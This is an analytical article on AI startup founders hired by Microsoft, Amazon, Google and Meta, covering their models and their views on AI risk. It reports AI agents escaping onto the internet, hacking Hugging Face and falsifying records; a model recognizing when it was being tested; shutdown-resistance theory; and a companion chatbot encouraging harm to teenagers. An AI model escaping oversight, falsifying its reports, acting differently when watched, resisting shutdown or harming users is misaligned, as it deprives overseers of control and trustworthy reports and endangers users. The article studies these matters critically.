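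Ergo is also some way behind on an outside measure. Lambert (2026) reported in *Podcast #21* that Ergo scored about 38 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Kimi scored in the low 40s, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, scored 65. Lambert still called Ergo the best American open-weight model in a while.

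Price and speed may matter more to Amazon than ranking first. In Amazon's tests on its own coding tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Kimi averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". That is a decent result for a group that spent its first months under Abbeel in an organization that was cutting staff and products. The most visible result of hiring Abbeel may turn out to be a model that writes software, which is far from Covariant's work on warehouse robots.

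### Google

Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024. With seven co-authors, he had written "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. He became a vice president of engineering and co-led Gemini, Google's main family of models. Gemini already existed when he arrived, and hundreds of people worked on it, so it is hard to say how much of its later progress is due to him.

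*Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026 to research methods of building models. He had stayed at Google about 22 months. California's weak limits on joining a competitor had helped Google hire him, and they also let him leave. A large company can make leaving expensive by paying in installments, but OpenAI could presumably afford to replace any pay he gave up.

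De Freitas returned to Google with Shazeer but has been much less visible. It is not clear whether he stayed after Shazeer left.

Google hired Mohan for a more specific job, working on AI agents for programming. In November 2025 he helped launch Antigravity, a coding tool in which developers hand tasks to AI agents and supervise their work. It competes directly with Windsurf's editor, which now belongs to Cognition. The Windsurf license therefore had a more obvious use at Google than the Character.AI license did.

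Google was still developing Antigravity in November 2026, when it added its new model, Gemini 4 Neon, to the tool. This suggests that the team's work has lasted, but Mohan's current title is unconfirmed, and he may no longer run the product.

### Meta

Wang got the broadest authority of the eight. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began asking people outside the company for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the story the two men told on a podcast. Zuckerberg called Wang, and they spoke for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place, recommending a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch.

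Zuckerberg hired Wang when Meta bought its 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Wang became chief AI officer and head of a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta wanted him because its Llama 4 models, built before he joined, were weak.

Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly double what it spent in 2025 and about nine or ten times what it paid for its share of Scale. At a meeting in late 2025, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him that the new model had to work. By his account, she said the financial consequences of failure would be "really, really bad".

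The first big public success was Muse, a personal AI agent app that Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026. It quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Meta can advertise a new app to its enormous existing audience, so early downloads are weak evidence of the quality of the app's model.

Muse Wonder followed on October 12. It was the first model from Wang's lab that Meta called frontier-class, and Meta claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, gave Muse Wonder 44 on the Intelligence Index, six points above Ergo and 21 below Claude Fable 5.2.

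The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta, because Fable came out four weeks later and Artificial Analysis tested the weaker of two versions, not Muse Wonder Full. But the 21-point gap is large, and a score of 44 is only slightly better than that of Kimi, a model anyone can download. "Frontier-class" seems generous for the version Artificial Analysis tested.

Meta has done better on price. A smaller model, Muse Ember, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, which matters because Meta wants to offer an assistant to billions of people. Meta's open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, did badly on most of the coding tests that Amazon ran, though Amazon had an interest in making its own model look good. But on the independent AutomationBench-AA it scored 49.7, a little ahead of OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.5 at 47.3.

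Wang has rebuilt Meta's model program and made it respectable again within about 16 months, but he has not caught up with the leaders. It is too early to say whether the spending Li warned about will pay off.

### Who stayed?

In the table, "at least" means that the count stops at the latest date for which the founder's post is confirmed.

| Founder | Deal | Months at the buyer | Current or latest confirmed post |
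|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | March 2024 | At least 24 | Chief executive of Microsoft AI, leading its work on models (March 2026) |
| Karén Simonyan | March 2024 | At least 20 | Chief scientist of Microsoft's superintelligence team (November 2025) |
| David Luan | June 2024 | 20 | Left Amazon for an unnamed venture |
| Pieter Abbeel | August 2024 | At least 23 | Head of Frontier Model Research at Amazon (July 2026) |
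| Noam Shazeer | August 2024 | 22 | Research at OpenAI |
| Daniel De Freitas | August 2024 | Unconfirmed | Returned to Google; current post unconfirmed |
| Alexandr Wang | June 2025 | At least 16 | Chief AI officer of Meta (October 2026) |
| Varun Mohan | July 2025 | Unconfirmed | Joined Google; current post unconfirmed |

At least two of the eight founders left within two years of being hired. That is a poor return if a buyer expected them to stay for the usual four-year vesting period. But their contract terms are private, and a buyer in a hurry may have thought two years of work was worth the price.

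Wang joined Meta a year after Luan joined Amazon and Shazeer joined Google. Luan and Shazeer were both still in their jobs after 16 months, so it is too early to conclude that Meta has been better than Amazon or Google at keeping people.

The table also covers only the founders it names, while the buyers were paying for teams. Adept looks worse when its other co-founders are included, because three of them left Amazon well before Luan did. But a team can also remain after its leader leaves. For example, Bryan Silverthorn, who came to Amazon from Adept, was still leading research on training agent models there when Luan left.

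Founders who stayed are not always doing the job the buyer hired them for. Suleyman no longer runs Microsoft's consumer products, as he was hired to do, and Abbeel's main assignment at Amazon is outside the field he was hired for. Abbeel's move looks like a success for Amazon, but Suleyman's is harder to judge until there are more results from Microsoft's models.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Senior AI researchers often change jobs, even those who never sold a startup. Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google since 1999 and led Gemini alongside Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Vinyals and two others. Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that by December the company had a founding team of 43 and had raised $1.2 billion, some of it from Google's parent company. Google lost three of Gemini's leaders in one summer, and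 only Shazeer had come through a license-and-hire deal. We would need to follow similar researchers whom the same companies hired in the usual way to find out whether these deals retain people any worse than ordinary job offers.

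## What do these leaders say about AI risk, and what have they done about it?

Suleyman and Wang, who lead model development at Microsoft and Meta, are still trying to build advanced AI, though both warn that people could lose control of it. Abbeel co-wrote an early mathematical account of when a machine would let people switch it off. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google after it refused to release their chatbot, and families later sued them over harm to children who used the chatbot they built at Character.AI. Luan, Mohan and Simonyan have said very little about risk in public.

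### Suleyman: from containment to a code of conduct

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman argued that AI and synthetic biology would spread as nearly every useful technology has. Its central idea is containment, the ability to monitor a technology, limit it and if necessary shut it down. He warned that governments risk catastrophe if they fail to contain these technologies, but that trying hard enough to do so could lead to mass surveillance. He proposed safety research, outside audits, treaties and control of the chip supply to buy time. He also urged AI's critics to help build it, because the people who make a technology shape it.

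By November 2025, Suleyman was calling for very advanced AI that serves people, concentrates on particular problems and has limited autonomy (*Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, 2025). A system for diagnosing disease, for instance, needs little freedom to choose its own goals. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. One company can act on this approach more easily than on the book's program, but the approach does nothing about developers who choose differently.

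Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. It runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists the main requirements:

- A model must never resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorized people.
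- It must refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, whatever its users or operators want.
- It must stay within the task it has been given, and text on a web page cannot change its rules.
- It must keep its reasoning visible and not hide its actions.
- Any other AI agent it delegates work to must have limits at least as strict and must also accept shutdown.

A model that breaks Microsoft's draft code of conduct has failed, even if it finishes the task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). This addresses a problem in training, where developers who reward a model only for finishing a task also reward any shortcuts it took.

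Some of the rules will be hard to apply. Security testers write attack code to prove a flaw is real, so a strict ban would also hinder defenders. Visible reasoning helps only if it is accurate, and a model's written reasoning can omit what produced its answer. Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment and plans to use a revised code in model development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether Microsoft can train a model to follow these rules.

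### Would Microsoft stop?

On the day Microsoft released the code, Suleyman called for the leading developers to coordinate. He told Herrera in *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) that this "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He saw several obstacles to placing outside evaluators inside companies, including finding a neutral party and agreeing on what the evaluators would do. He would not say whether Microsoft was joining a safety pact that OpenAI's chief executive had hinted at. An Anthropic researcher had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity, which Suleyman called "not really a helpful frame".

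His language became stronger in November. He called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, according to *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026). On November 30 he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that developers should then "stop entirely", according to *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026).

Abhijith points out that Microsoft is meanwhile racing to build frontier AI and putting AI agents into Windows 11. Suleyman's earlier comments strengthen this objection. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, published in November 2025, he said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that helps build better AI, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should".

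In the same interview, Suleyman replied that he had never opposed progress. "We are accelerationists," he said, adding that he wanted technology to move as fast as possible but not without constraints. He also rejected the idea of a race. *The Coming Wave* argues that people worried about AI should be building it, and someone who believes that is not a hypocrite for doing so.

Suleyman's position is consistent, but it depends on whether the constraints would ever stop any work. In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft committed to pausing work on a model if it could not sufficiently reduce certain severe risks, including those from weapons and advanced autonomy. Microsoft makes that judgment itself, which may be why Suleyman's call for outside disclosure matters more than his promise to stop. The promise also restricts Microsoft fairly little for now, because its models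 are well behind the best. A rule against building what nobody can align would affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first.

### The dispute with Anthropic over conscious AI

Two days after the code came out, Suleyman criticized how Anthropic trains its model, Claude. Anthropic trains Claude using a long document it calls a constitution, in which it writes that it does not know whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter for their own sake, but that the issue is "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman (2026) raises three objections in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*.

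He argues that the reasoning is circular because Anthropic trains Claude on a text that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, and people then take Claude's repetition of that uncertainty as a sign of an inner life. He also objects that Anthropic encourages humanlike traits in Claude, such as curiosity about its own existence, which make it seem to have a self to protect. He thinks consciousness probably requires a living body, because it likely evolved to help organisms stay alive and a language model has no comparable need to keep itself stable.

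Anthropic accepts much of the first point. It writes in Claude's constitution that it does not treat Claude's reports about consciousness as evidence, because they are influenced by training data that includes the constitution itself. Both sides therefore agree that these reports don't show whether Claude is conscious, and the remaining worry is that they will persuade users anyway. On biology, Anthropic lists Claude's different material and lack of survival needs among the reasons for doubt. It says that it could train Claude to deny being a moral patient, but that the evidence does not justify such confidence. Suleyman writes that the science of consciousness "is not settled", which is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that AIs are not conscious.

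His larger concern is control. He describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, told to maximize their score on a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet, hacked the AI model host Hugging Face and falsified their records. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people were violating their rights. Nothing in his account suggests that these agents believed this, so the incident is evidence that ordinary goal-seeking can be dangerous. Such a belief could plausibly make an agent more dangerous, but the incident isn't evidence that it would.

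Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize human oversight but also wants it to feel free to refuse as a "conscientious objector". *We must not sleepwalk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman considers this phrase loaded. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task, but not to lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to get its way. Microsoft's code also requires refusals, for example when a user wants help with an attack, so the two companies' rules overlap more than Suleyman's objection suggests.

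Anthropic and Suleyman differ on whether a model should have values of its own. Anthropic worries that a model trained only to obey would have no ethical grounding if it stopped obeying, while Suleyman worries that a sense of its own interests would give a model a reason to stop obeying. A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and compare how they respond to correction and shutdown.

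Anthropic's welfare measures have been modest. When it retired Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog. Suleyman sees this as treating software like a moral patient. Anthropic argues that such steps take few resources and would matter if the model's interests turned out to count morally.

Suleyman later clarified that he does not think AI consciousness is impossible and would change his view if evidence emerged, but that if it is possible, "developing conscious AIs would be reckless", according to Landymore's *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (2026). This narrows the disagreement, but it also means that somebody has to look for the evidence. Suleyman has said that Microsoft will not adopt welfare measures like Anthropic's and that he will oppose them while he has his job, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says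 Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026). Microsoft has a financial interest in both sides of this argument, since it has invested in Anthropic and, as Constantin notes, Suleyman wants to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models.

### Wang: from deterring rivals to keeping control

Wang was still running Scale AI when he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They begin by warning that one country could use superintelligence to overpower all the others, or lose control of it and harm everyone. Either way, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it first.

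Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals could stop a country's bid for AI dominance. Large AI projects depend on huge data centers and power supplies that are hard to hide or defend. A rival could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. If every government knows this, none should expect a sudden bid for dominance to succeed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest building data centers away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would bring which response. They also want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to make more chips in the United States.

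Critics including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that governments could detect the danger in time. A data center looks much the same from outside whether it is running a chatbot or automating AI research. A government that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but if it acts sooner, it may attack an ordinary commercial project and start a war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that governments can learn a good deal from spies, hacking and insiders, since AI companies have many employees and imperfect security. They also think that handing AI research over to AI, with people no longer involved, is a recognizable line, and that deterrence has worked before without perfect information. This answer is reasonable if the handover is abrupt, but if AI takes over a little more of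 the research each month, a rival may be unable to tell when the line has been crossed.

Wang returned to the subject in a November 2026 post titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He cited the AI-assisted, computer-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He also wrote that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI" and urged the industry to leave its default path.

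Wang has not reversed himself, because the 2025 paper already included loss of control among the dangers. But deterrence was mainly a job for governments and required little of Scale AI. The new post is about what AI companies do, and Wang now runs one of the largest AI programs in the world. He still has a lot of latitude, because the word "unconstrained" does not rule out self-improvement under limits that Meta chooses.

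Meta set limits for its Muse models in the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it published in 2026 with Muse Spark, the first of them. Meta tests a model for dangerous abilities in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and escaping human control, and compares the results with thresholds for release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta decided this was not a reason to delay the release. But a model's good behavior after it has detected a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and Wang's warning gives Meta more reason to take this problem seriously.

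### Abbeel: when would a machine let people switch it off?

Abbeel's main contribution on risk is *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a paper he co-wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell while at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper analyzes a simple decision problem in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person decide whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but is unsure whether the action is good.

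Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action only when it is bad. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 better than acting. A robot with this goal would leave its off switch alone because that serves its goal, without needing a separate rule.

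The advantage comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring, because both choices yield 10. The incentive can also vanish when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person wrongly blocks a good action, or wrongly allows a bad one, with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e* on average, which beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot became 95% sure that the action was good, it would defer only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time.

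So a more confident robot has less reason to listen, which is fine if its confidence is justified. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the guarantee can fail if programmers make mistakes in the robot's goal or in its picture of human values. The robot may then be confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch. The guarantee in the original paper depends on the robot already wanting what is good for the person, and nobody knows how to ensure that for today's large models.

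Abbeel has said much less about risk since joining Amazon. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, before he took over its frontier research. The framework sets limits for dangerous abilities, including the automation of AI research. His group's open-weight model, Ergo, raises a more practical problem because Amazon cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

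### Shazeer and De Freitas: releasing companions to the public

De Freitas and Shazeer worked at Google on a chatbot called Meena, later renamed LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported that they wanted to release it to the public, but executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 to start Character.AI. Shazeer later told an interviewer that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

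Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022. Users could create a character with almost any personality, talk to it for as long as they liked and share it with others. The company accepted American users from the age of 13. Shazeer presented the product mainly as entertainment, where a false statement does less harm than it would in a search engine. But a companion chatbot can do harm in other ways, especially to a lonely teenager who comes to depend on it.

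Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, both its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, arguing that they had released a dangerous product to children. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Two Texas families sued that December. One said a chatbot had suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents was an understandable response to limits on his screen time. Families in Colorado and New York also sued in 2025.

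Google replied that it and Character.AI were separate companies and that it had played no part in designing or managing the chatbot. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, and the founders disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and let most of Garcia's claims go forward, including claims against Google. To connect Google to the case, Garcia's lawyers pointed to the founders' work there before they left and to the $2.7 billion license-and-hire deal that brought them back.

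Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the cases in all four states, and the terms are private. No court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths and injuries, or whether Google shared responsibility.

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. Both changes came after the founders had left, so the credit belongs to the new management, which was probably responding in part to the lawsuits. The caution Google's executives showed in holding LaMDA back looks better now than it did in 2021, although they had not predicted these particular harms. Neither founder appears to have explained in public what he would do differently.

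### Luan, Mohan and Simonyan

Luan's public statements are mostly about making agents more capable and reliable. He treated the approach of AGI as a reason to leave Amazon and work on AGI full time. The nearest thing to a safety argument is in Adept's 2022 launch announcement, where the company called models that use existing software the most practical and safest path to general intelligence, because they would be narrower than models acting on their own. It was a company statement, and agents have since become far more independent than the ones Adept described.

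Simonyan has left nearly all the talking about the risks of superintelligence to Suleyman. Mohan has spoken often about coding agents as products, but he seems to have made no substantial public statement about the dangers of advanced AI. This doesn't mean that either man shares his employer's position or is unconcerned.
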